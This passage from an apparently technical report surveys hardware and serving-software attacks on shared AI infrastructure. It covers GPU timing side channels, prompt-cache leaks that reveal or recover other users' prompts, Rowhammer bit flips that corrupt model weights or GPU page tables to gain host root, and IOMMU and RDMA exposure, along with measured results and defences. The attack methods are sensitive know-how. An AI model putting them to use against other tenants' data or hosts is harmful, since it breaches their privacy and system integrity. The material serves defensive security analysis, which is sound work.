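Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, went further and inferred what a victim in another partition was doing. They studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU so closely that GPU programs can work directly on data in the CPU's memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each region of that memory. By default, after 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves its data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

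All partitions share one pool of these counters and one driver. The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of their own data and times them. The moves take longer if the victim's program is keeping the driver busy, for example by requesting memory. The table shows how often a classifier identified the victim's program from these delays.

| What the victim ran | Number of candidates | Correct | Chance |
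| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU program | 25 | 94% | 4% |
| Language model | 20 | 94% | 5% |
| Program on the CPU only | 25 | 89% | 4% |
| Language model, with a classifier trained at another provider | 20 | 72% | 5% |

The last row is the most realistic, because an attacker would normally practise on a machine other than the victim's. The researchers also estimated how many tokens a small model, Gemma 3 1B, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested 20 prompts, one at a time, whereas a busy service handles many requests together.

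NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink. The leak is coarse in that it reveals the model and the amount of text but none of the words. The NVLink argument is weaker, because the attack doesn't require a shared link between GPUs. The researchers recommend giving each partition its own counters and protecting it from delays that other partitions cause in the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs already provide separate drivers, but not on Arm-based machines such as the GH200.

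### Between GPUs with no link

Giving each customer a whole GPU may not prevent timing leaks either. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found a leak between GPUs that had no NVLink connection and shared only the host computer's main memory.

The leak probably comes from the IOMMU, a protective measure that limits which host memory each GPU can reach. The IOMMU keeps its page tables in host memory. When a victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the IOMMU has to look up many addresses, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. At the same data rate, writes spread over a large area of memory slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small area had almost no effect. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched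 it on again. Switching it off permanently would be a poor fix, because a GPU could then reach memory that belongs to others.

The victim in the main tests was a language model that kept some of its weights in main memory instead of on the GPU, so data moved constantly between the two. The attacker estimated the length of each answer from how long each slowdown lasted. When the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means the same order. This worked in six of nine attempts on newly started victims. The researchers had set the length of each answer in these tests. When they let the model end its own answers, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

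Response length can also reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are short. On one small model, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5 percent accuracy. The method was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and failed on Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the forbidden prompts at full length.

The attack worked only when requests were at least a couple of seconds apart and the host's memory was busy, although the attacker could create that load. It did no better than chance in a more typical setup, in which vLLM kept a 7-billion-parameter model on the GPU and stored only its KV cache in main memory. This was probably because the data moved in short bursts. Providers who keep part of a model in main memory on shared hosts are most at risk.

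### A second channel inside the serving software

Users of a chatbot service share one process, so neither the operating system nor the GPU's page tables separate them. The process takes most of the GPU's memory at startup and divides it among requests itself.

The process also reuses parts of its KV cache across requests. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the model can skip processing that part and start its answer sooner. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that on an NVIDIA L40S, reusing the results for 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds, and reusing those for 4,096 tokens saved about 300 milliseconds.

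The software finds reusable text by means of keys. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash, a kind of short fingerprint, for each one. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, each key depends on the block's text and the previous key:

key₁ = H(first 16 tokens)

key₂ = H(key₁, next 16 tokens)

The calculation doesn't use the user's identity, so the same text produces the same keys for everyone. Someone who suspects a rival is using the service to edit a particular contract could submit the start of that contract. A quick response would suggest somebody had recently sent the same text.

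### Testing commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They used their own accounts as both victim and attacker:

1. The victim's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. The attacker's account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and records the time to the first token of the answer.
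3. For comparison, an account sends an entirely new random prompt and records the time.
4. The researchers collect 250 timings of each kind and compare them.

Without caching, both sets of timings should follow the same distribution. The researchers compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 million tests. They tested a single account first, then two accounts in one organisation, and finally two unrelated accounts.

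Eight providers reused cached prompts, seven of them between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, not the chat models tested. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated.

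The test detects a difference between two large groups of timings. An attacker has to judge a single response, which is harder because network delays can hide a cache hit. Cached prompts were still fairly easy to identify at most of the affected services, but accuracy fell towards chance for prompts well below 1,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Sun and Xiao, relying on the providers' documentation, report that by late 2026 commercial services generally limited each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

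These limits protect only customers with separate accounts. Some companies resell access to language models and send all their customers' requests through one account. The provider can't distinguish those customers, so they may still share a cache.

### Recovering an unknown prompt

Confirming a guess about what someone wrote is easier than discovering the text. In principle, an attacker can discover it one token at a time by guessing the next token, checking whether the cache contains it, and continuing. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement helped little because the first attempt put their own guess in the cache.

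In *I Know What You Asked*, a 2025 paper from the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on their own server by watching the order of responses instead of their speed. The serving program, SGLang, prioritized waiting requests that shared the most text with the cache. The attacker used another language model to suggest likely next tokens and submitted each guess among filler requests. A correct guess matched more of the cached text, so SGLang processed it ahead of requests that were already waiting.

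On an A100 running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack recovered at least part of 95 percent of prompts without prior knowledge. If the attacker knew the template, which anyone using the same app might know, the figure for the user's own entries was 99 percent. In one example, the attacker needed 60 guesses to learn the sex, age, weight and height that someone had entered into a health planner.

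The headline success rates include partial recoveries. In the hardest set of 180 prompts, the attacker fully recovered 56, partly recovered 102 and failed on 22. A full attack typically took thousands of guesses, not counting the filler, with only one other person using the server. In a separate test, the attacker recovered less text once more than 200 people were using the server, because their requests pushed older text out of the cache.

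Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged it and discussions with SGLang were under way. By 2026, SGLang served requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal this attack used. The attack was never tried on a commercial service, where request limits and many servers would make it harder.

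### Why hiding a cache hit doesn't work

Gu and colleagues suggested that providers could keep a shared cache but delay responses that use it, so that they take as long as responses that don't. Users would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save GPU time.

Sun and Xiao showed that this saved time also shows up in the timing of other requests. Serving software processes its queue in steps and doesn't idle while requests are waiting, so when one request needs less work, every request behind it moves forward. In one test, a 1,024-token cache hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore test a guess by submitting it and timing their own short requests placed around it, without timing the guess itself.

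The researchers tested this on a single vLLM server handling replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity. They scored the attack by its "advantage", the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. One attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For a 1,024-token text, the guess's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19.

False alarms matter when the attacker has many guesses to check. The researchers put the false-alarm rate below 0.61 percent. If an attacker tried 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the cache, the attack would find nearly all 100 but could also raise about 60 false alarms, so roughly 62 percent of its positive results would be right. If only 10 of the texts were in the cache, that figure could fall to 14 percent. The method is better suited to checking a few strong suspicions than to a broad search.

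In a more practical test, a victim questioned a system that looks up passages in Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. Given four candidate passages and the time of the question, the attacker picked the right passage in 85 to 97 percent of cases. Spreading requests over several servers weakened the attack, especially when the provider chose a server without considering the cache, but it also reduced the benefit of caching. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service.

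### Defences and their costs

The most dependable defence against cache leaks is to keep each customer's cached text separate. vLLM supports this with a salt, an extra value that the software includes when it computes the first key:

key₁ = H(salt, first 16 tokens)

Every later key depends on the first, so two customers with different salts never get matching keys, even for identical text. Calculating the keys takes almost no computing time, but the GPU must process the same text again for each customer.

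Estimates conflict on how much of the benefit of caching is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different people rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *CachePrune* (2026) states that ending sharing between users removes most of the gain. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured up to 2.66 times the throughput of systems with isolated caches when users shared cache entries only for text that a detector had classified as harmless.

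The workload probably explains the difference. If ten customers ask about the same 4,000-token document, separate caches mean processing it ten times, but they add no work if the customers send unrelated letters. Many shared beginnings are instructions that an app adds to every prompt, and the app can still reuse them if each account has its own salt. A service can also leave its standard instructions unsalted and apply the salt only from the start of the user's text. This reveals only that someone used the instructions, which hardly matters if they are public.

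Sharing only text that seems harmless carries more risk. A detector may flag a credit card number but not a public document that happens to be significant, and the fact that someone consulted that document would still leak.

Making response times less precise is a poor substitute for separation. *Governing the KV Cache* proposed random delays that typically vary by about 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao's attack kept an advantage of about 0.99 against these delays for cache hits of 1,024 tokens or more. Rounding response times up to fixed intervals also fails, because an attacker can time a request to finish just after a boundary, so that a slightly faster response falls into the previous interval.

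| Defence | Effect | Measured or expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cache or salt for each customer | Stops cache leaks between customers | Repeated processing of common text; selective sharing reached up to 2.66 times the throughput |
| Delaying only responses that use the cache | Fails against Sun and Xiao's attack | Users lose the faster replies |
| Random delay for every response | Cuts the advantage to 0.1 if long enough | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response on average |
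| Releasing all responses as if nobody shared a cache | Could stop the leak completely on one server | Users gain nothing from shared text; the server needs extra waiting time |
| Separate memory controllers for each customer | Nearly eliminates the leak between unlinked GPUs | Limits where jobs can run; effect on speed not measured |
| Constant memory traffic | Reduced Song and colleagues' attack to chance | 256 MiB of memory in constant use; effect on speed not measured |
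| A whole server for each customer | Removes the shared hardware inside the server | Idle GPUs, processors and memory |

Song and colleagues recommend limiting the leak between unlinked GPUs by placing customers on different memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to main memory. On a server with two processors, a victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. This is easy to do if the server has suitable space, but a two-processor machine could probably separate only two groups of customers this way, however many GPUs it had.

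A dedicated server avoids the need to find and fix each shared component, including any that researchers haven't discovered. But it wastes the most hardware and doesn't protect people who use the same chatbot from one another, because the serving software can still share cached text among them.

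## Can one user corrupt another's data by disturbing GPU memory?

On some GPUs, one user can change another's data without writing to it. A technique called Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows. In 2025 researchers used it to ruin neural networks on a graphics card. In 2026 they used it to change the GPU's page tables, which gave one program access to everything in GPU memory and, in some tests, control of the host machine.

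The attacks work on several NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. NVIDIA advises customers to turn on ECC (error-correcting code), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. ECC stopped the first four attacks but not the fifth, GPUThor. Tests on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100, have found no bit flips, but they covered little of the memory.

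### How reading memory can change it

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip opens the whole row and copies it into a buffer. This slightly disturbs the rows beside it, so their cells lose charge faster. The chip normally refreshes every row, restoring its charge, before any cell loses enough to change its bit. But if a program opens one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can change.

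Researchers described this effect in CPU memory in 2014. It has become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that flipping a bit took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4 and 4,800 in a type used in phones.

Page tables and bounds checks don't prevent Rowhammer, because every read the attacker makes is permitted and within bounds. Both protections control which addresses a program can use, but the disturbance depends on where the data sits on the chip.

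### Why GPUs seemed harder to attack

An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA keeps this layout secret, and even an administrator can't look it up. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) worked it out by timing memory accesses. Memory chips divide their rows into banks, and each bank can have only one row open at a time, so alternating between two addresses takes longer when they are in different rows of the same bank.

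GPU memory is also slow to respond. One read takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly five times as long as on a CPU, and the card that Lin and colleagues attacked, an RTX A6000, refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds. A single thread can therefore make only about 77,000 reads between refreshes:

23 milliseconds ÷ 300 nanoseconds ≈ 77,000

The 77,000 openings are too few, even though the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300, because an attacker has to divide them among many rows. The memory chips have a defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so an attacker can overwhelm it by also reading many decoy rows. Hu and colleagues estimate that this leaves a single thread with fewer than 6,000 openings for each row.

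Lin and colleagues solved this problem by reading from many GPU threads in parallel, which opened rows about five times as fast. They also timed the reads to match the chip's refreshes, so that the defence missed the same row every time. They tested four of the card's 384 banks for about 30 hours each and found eight flipped bits in total.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the size of the number is:

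2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

Take a weight with an exponent of 11, which is 01011 in binary, and a fraction of 512:

2^(11 − 15) × (1 + 512 ÷ 1,024) = 0.0625 × 1.5 = 0.09375

If the first bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11011, or 27:

2^(27 − 15) × 1.5 = 4,096 × 1.5 = 6,144

| Bit that flips from 0 to 1 | New weight | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.09381 | 0.07% larger |
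| Seventh-lowest bit of the fraction | 0.09766 | 4% larger |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 6,144 | 65,536 times as large |

A network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. A weight of 6,144 among others of about 0.1 will usually dominate the sum, so later layers receive a meaningless number. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network, so an attacker can do this damage almost anywhere in the model by flipping that bit to 1.

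Lin and colleagues tested this on five image-recognition networks. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same A6000, with ECC off. The attacker found a vulnerable bit in their own memory and released that memory. The victim's program received it and stored weights there, and the attacker then flipped the bit. The researchers made 50 attempts on each network, each time with a different weight over the vulnerable bit, which took about half an hour.

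The worst bit flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent, no better than random guessing. Two of the four flips tested hit the highest exponent bit and ruined all five networks. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect, which is consistent with the table.

These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the networks' accuracy by more than 99 percent on average. The test depended on a memory manager that immediately reuses memory that a program releases. The researchers left CUDA's standard allocator, which reuses memory more slowly, for later work. They also found no flip in the right position to ruin a model with 32-bit weights, but they had only eight flips to choose from, so that may have been chance.

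### From model weights to page tables

A flipped bit in a page table can break the memory isolation between all the GPU's users, whereas one in a model's weights damages only that model. NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in global memory, on the same chips as the users' data. Each entry holds the number of a physical page of memory. If an entry holds 5 (0101 in binary) and its first bit flips, it becomes 13 (1101), and the program that uses the entry can access page 13 even though the driver never gave it permission.

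Access to one arbitrary page isn't worth much, so attackers aim for a page that holds another of their own page tables. The attack has four steps:

1. Find a bit that flips reliably.
2. Get the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables over that bit, and a second one where the changed entry will point.
3. Flip the bit, so that the attacker's program can write to the second page table.
4. Write new entries in the second table that point to any page in GPU memory.

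NVIDIA's driver has some protection against this because it normally keeps page tables in a separate region, far from any row that a user can read. But when that region fills up, the driver takes more space from the same pool as user data. An attacker can fill the region by creating many page-table entries and, because the driver places memory predictably, can work out where the next page table will go.

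Three research groups published attacks of this kind in 2026. Hu and colleagues' GDDRHammer caused flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards tested. It averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 for GPUHammer's method on the same cards, partly because it reads the rows on both sides of the target and attacks several banks at once. Individual cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. About 9 percent of the flips were in positions that the page-table attack could use.

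GDDRHammer also reached the host's memory. Each page-table entry has a field that records whether the page is in GPU memory or CPU memory, and an attacker who can write entries can change this field. In the test, a GPU program read and overwrote a secret in a separate program on the CPU. This took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for a suitable bit flip. The victim program printed the address of its secret, so the attack didn't have to find it, but the researchers confirmed that they could read and write all of the CPU's memory.

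The second attack, GeForge (Wan, Guo and colleagues), works in largely the same way. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GeForge and GDDRHammer both took over the host with the IOMMU switched off. If enabled, the IOMMU would have stopped both, whatever the GPU's page tables contained.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also bypassed the IOMMU, by changing data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusts. Flaws in the driver then gave the researchers root access, meaning full control of the host's operating system.

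The IOMMU has no effect on what happens inside GPU memory, so it doesn't protect the GPU's users from each other in any of these attacks. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to steal secret keys from another user's program, which was running NVIDIA's encryption library. The two programs took turns on the GPU. They also copied a language model's weights. In a third test, they changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, and the accuracy of image-recognition models fell from as much as 80 percent to zero. This attack didn't change the weights, so the periodic weight check described earlier would miss it.

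Google paid the researchers a bounty of $600 for reporting GPUBreach. NVIDIA told them that it might update its security notice.

### What ECC does and what it costs

NVIDIA doesn't publish how its ECC works. From the errors they caused on an A6000, Lin and colleagues inferred that the GPU stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. What happens next depends on how many bits have flipped in the same 16 bytes:

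| Flipped bits | What ECC does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Repairs the bit | The program continues normally |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it | The GPU stops and needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake it for a one-bit error and "repair" the wrong bit | The program continues with wrong data |

GPUHammer, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach caused so few bit flips that two were unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes, so ECC would have repaired the damage. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure ECC was on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. This was good advice for the attacks known at the time.

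ECC stores one extra byte for every 16, which takes up 6.25 percent of memory. On the 48 GB A6000, that is about 3 GB, enough for the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters at two bytes each. ECC also slows machine-learning inference on the A6000 by up to 10 percent. Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3 to 10 percent and a loss of up to 12 percent of memory bandwidth, which language models depend on heavily.

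Because of these drawbacks, GPUs with GDDR6 memory normally come with ECC switched off. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off. Customers can't always turn it on. The GPUThor tests used three kinds of card rented from a provider that offered no way to do so.

### GPUThor

The earlier attacks opened each decoy row as often as the row that did the damage, so most of the openings were of decoys. Attacks on CPU memory had long done better by opening the damaging row more often. This didn't work on GPUs at first, because the GPU merges repeated reads of the same row into one. Lin and colleagues avoided this merging by spreading the reads across threads. They also found that the chips' defence activates much less often than earlier work had assumed. Together, these findings let them open the damaging row 6.6 times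 as often as GPUHammer had.

With ECC off, GPUThor produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards. The best-known attack on DDR4 memory in CPUs reaches about 550,000. The table uses figures from Lin and colleagues' comparison, which were scaled up from small samples, so GPUHammer's 8 flips in half a gigabyte become 16 per gigabyte. The GDDRHammer figure comes from a test on one card and is lower than the average for all 16 cards.

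| Attack | Cards | Flips per GB, ECC off | What the attacker gained | Does the IOMMU protect the host? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Damage to another user's model | The attack doesn't reach the host |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | GPU memory and the host | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | GPU memory and the host | Yes |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | GPU memory and the host | No |
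| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | GPU memory and the host, even with ECC on | Only against some errors when ECC is on |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | GPU memory and the host | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | GPU memory and the host | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | GPU memory and the host | No |

More flips also make the page-table attack much faster, because the attacker soon finds one in a useful position. The whole attack took 22 hours on the A6000 with ECC off and GPUHammer's method, but only about a minute on each of the four cards with GPUThor.

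When flips are this common, some fall close together. Among roughly 189,000 flips on the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes, which ECC can't repair. They also found two cases of three flips, both on the A5000. They ran all these tests with ECC off, so we can only predict from these counts what would happen with it on.

They could test that prediction only on the A6000, which they owned. With ECC on, four days of attacks on four banks caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. A cloud provider takes about 18 minutes on average to bring a failed machine back, so a persistent attacker could keep it out of service for nearly a quarter of the time:

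18 minutes ÷ (61 minutes of attack + 18 minutes of repair) ≈ 23%

The damage can outlast the reset because, after each of these errors, the GPU retires the affected row and uses one of only eight spares in that bank. On the A6000, the ninth error in one bank came within 18 hours, and the GPU then marked itself as faulty and eligible for replacement. Lin and colleagues point out that dishonest owners could use this to claim new cards under warranty.

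The A6000 is the only card on which GPUThor demonstrated root access with ECC on, although some press accounts suggested that it did so on all four cards. It gained root access in two ways, and the IOMMU stops only one of them.

The first way is to flip two bits. The GPU detects the error, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs. Until then, the attacker's program can use the corrupted page-table entry to change the host's record of the attacker's privileges, which takes less than a millisecond. The new privileges remain after the GPU crashes. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, and it assumed that the attacker already knew where the host kept the record.

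The second way uses three flipped bits. ECC treats them as a single error and changes a fourth bit, and the program keeps running. The attacker can then take as long as necessary to continue as in GPUBreach, which works even with the IOMMU on. However, Lin and colleagues found only one error of this kind in four banks.

Finding suitable bits without crashing the GPU took about four days, although the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, because other programs would make the placement of page tables harder to predict. With ECC on, an attacker on a busy shared GPU is probably more likely to crash everyone's work than to gain root access.

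### Other defences

Operators can watch for attacks by monitoring the GPU's count of the errors it repairs, since a sudden rise suggests that someone is attacking the memory. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, though. Ordinary users can also read it, so an attacker can tell when a bit has flipped even though ECC has repaired it. Hiding the counter wouldn't be enough, because a GPU kernel takes about 3 milliseconds longer to finish when the GPU repairs an error, and the attacker can measure that delay.

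OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, warned its members that a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. It told them to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on, starting with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards. Neither setting fully stops GPUThor, but with both on, an attacker who wants root access has to rely on the rare three-bit errors.

Changes to the driver could make page-table attacks harder. Hu and colleagues suggest always keeping page tables physically apart from user data and allocating memory less predictably. The driver would have to account for the chips' physical layout, because rows with consecutive addresses are often not neighbours. These changes would protect the page tables but not ordinary data such as model weights.

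A lasting solution probably needs new hardware. Stronger error correction could repair several bit flips at once, but it would use more memory and bandwidth. Memory chips could also count how often each row opens and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has measured the overhead of most of these defences on a GPU.

Some newer memory already has a related feature, refresh management, which protects against corrupted data by giving the chip extra time for refreshes after heavy use. However, in *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this feature as a side channel to leak data.

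### GPUs on which nobody found flips

Researchers have tried these attacks on many other NVIDIA GPUs without success.

| GPU | Attack tried | Extent of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (HBM2e memory) | GPUHammer | Four banks, 30 hours each |
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GPUHammer | Four banks, 30 hours each |
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GPUThor | 1 GB |
| RTX 6000 Ada, eight cards | GDDRHammer | Six banks at a time |
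| A30 (HBM2 memory) | GPUThor | 1 GB |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and workstation cards of the Ada generation | GPUThor | 1 GB each |

According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA also says in its August 2026 notice on GPUThor that the researchers flipped bits on the four GDDR6 workstation cards but saw no flips on the other types of memory they tested "using the same patterns".

That qualification matters because a test that flips no bits may only mean that the researchers used the wrong pattern. The A6000 itself looked safe at first because Lin and colleagues' earliest patterns in 2025 flipped nothing. They found their eight flips only after changing which rows they read. When they later compared the two methods on an A6000, GPUHammer's produced 22 flips and GPUThor's produced 57,247.

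The GPU's processor doesn't seem to determine whether bits flip. The A10 has the same processor design as the A6000, and the laptop RTX 3080 has the same design as the A4000, yet only the A6000 and A4000, both workstation cards, had flips. The memory chips and their built-in defences are a more likely explanation. If so, two cards sold under the same name could differ in vulnerability when their memory comes from different manufacturers. All of Hu and colleagues' cards had Samsung memory, as did the A6000 in the GPUThor tests.

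HBM has the same physical weakness. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that connected HBM2 chips to special test equipment and flipped bits after about 20,000 row openings. A program on an A100 has less precise control over the memory than that equipment, and it also has to get past the GPU's other defences.

Data-centre GPUs also handle errors better. On the A100 and later models, an error that ECC can't repair normally stops only the program that encountered it, so crashing other users' work is harder. HBM3, a newer type of memory, has additional error correction inside the chips, and TechSpot reports that this correction turns on automatically in the Hopper and Blackwell generations. But similar correction in the DDR5 memory used with CPUs has not stopped Rowhammer, and three bit flips in certain positions could still go undetected.

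Sharing an A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 between strangers is therefore a proven risk, and turning on ECC only reduces it. No attack on the A100 is known, but the evidence for its safety is a search of four banks with a method that is now out of date. There is even less evidence that newer GPUs are safe, because GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor didn't test the H100 or any Blackwell model. MIG might add some protection on these GPUs, since its partitions use separate memory controllers and should rarely have neighbouring rows. GPUBreach didn't study MIG because nobody had yet shown Rowhammer on the kind of GPU that uses it.

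## What can go wrong when devices access memory without the CPU?

A device that accesses main memory by itself can read or change any program's data, because the CPU's page tables don't apply to it. The main safeguard is the IOMMU, which limits which parts of main memory each device can reach. Many machines run with it off or in a mode that checks nothing, partly because vendors' guides recommend this for fast transfers between GPUs and network cards. Direct transfers between machines rely on short access keys that usually cross the network unencrypted.

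### Staged and direct transfers

A GPU exchanges data with main memory, other GPUs and the network. A staged transfer copies the data into a temporary buffer in main memory on the way, while a direct transfer skips this buffer.

Data in main memory may need to be copied within main memory before the GPU can fetch it. The OS kernel can move ordinary memory or write it out to disk while a program runs, and a GPU reading that memory would then get the wrong data. The driver library therefore copies the data into "pinned" memory, which the kernel leaves in place, and the GPU fetches it from there. A program can avoid the extra copy by pinning its own buffer.

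Staging adds more work when a GPU sends data to another machine:

1. The GPU copies the data into a buffer in main memory.
2. The CPU waits for the copy to finish and tells the network card to send it.
3. The network card reads the buffer and sends the data.
4. The receiving machine does the same in reverse.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA removes the buffers at both ends. RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one machine read or write another's memory over a network without involving the other machine's OS kernel. With GPUDirect, that memory can be on a GPU:

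1. The program registers a region of GPU memory with the network card. The drivers check the request and give the card the region's addresses.
2. The program writes a send request to the card's queue and signals the card, without a system call.
3. The card reads the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processors and its expansion cards.
4. The receiving card writes the data straight into the other GPU's memory.

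A program registers a memory region once and can then reuse it for any number of transfers. As with GPU work, the OS kernel checks the setup but has little visibility into the transfers that follow.

| Transfer | Staged route | Direct route | Protection on the direct route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main memory to GPU | Through a pinned buffer | GPU reads the program's own pinned memory | Driver check at setup; IOMMU |
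| GPU to GPU in one server | Through main memory | Over PCIe or NVLink | GPU page tables; IOMMU for some PCIe traffic |
| GPU to another machine | Through main memory at both ends | Network card reads and writes GPU memory | Access keys; IOMMU for some PCIe traffic |

### How much time direct transfers save

Potluri, Hamidouche and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Inter-node MPI Communication using GPUDirect RDMA for InfiniBand Clusters with NVIDIA GPUs*, compared direct transfers with a well-tuned staged design. Direct transfers cut the delay by 69 percent for a 4-byte message and 32 percent for a 128 KB message. They doubled the bandwidth for 4 KB messages and raised it by 35 percent for 64 KB messages. The gain shrinks as messages grow because staging software can split a large message into pieces and send one while copying the next. The researchers combined the two methods because processors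 of the time handled large reads between devices poorly.

Those machines are very old, and current servers have a stronger reason to avoid staging. Take a server with eight GPUs and eight network cards, each of which sends 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second. Staging would write all this data to main memory and read it back:

8 × 50 GB per second × 2 = 800 GB per second

A server with two processors, each with eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory, can move at most about 614 GB per second to and from main memory. The CPU's caches might absorb some of the traffic, but the server would also be receiving data, which would double the load. Staging data in main memory would therefore slow down a large training job however well the software overlapped the copies.

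### How the IOMMU checks a transfer

*Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that the driver checks a GPU program's right to use main memory only once, when it maps that memory for the GPU. The CPU doesn't check the reads and writes that follow. If the driver makes a mistake or an attacker changes the GPU's page tables, only the IOMMU can block improper access.

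The IOMMU checks a device's memory accesses against a page table that the OS kernel maintains, much as the CPU checks a program's accesses. It translates permitted addresses and blocks access to the rest. It keeps recent translations in a small cache to save time.

The cost depends mostly on that cache. Neugebauer, Antichi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding PCIe performance for end host networking*, estimated that it held 64 entries on the Intel processors they tested. With ordinary 4 KB pages, it covers:

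64 × 4 KB = 256 KB

When a device used more memory than the 64 cached address translations covered, a lookup added about 330 nanoseconds. The rate of 64-byte reads fell by almost 70 percent and the rate of 256-byte reads by about 30 percent, while reads of 512 bytes or more did not slow down. With 2 MB pages, the same 64 entries would cover 128 MB. Machine-learning programs mostly move large blocks of data, so they should slow down much less than a program that handles small network packets. However, newer network cards are many times faster, which leaves less time to complete each lookup without delaying transfers.

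The OS kernel must also clear old translations when it withdraws memory from a device, or the device could keep using it. Zhu and colleagues describe four settings:

| IOMMU setting | What it checks | How Linux clears old translations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Nothing | No clearing needed |
| Pass-through | Nothing | No clearing needed |
| Deferred | Every access | Empties the whole cache within 10 milliseconds |
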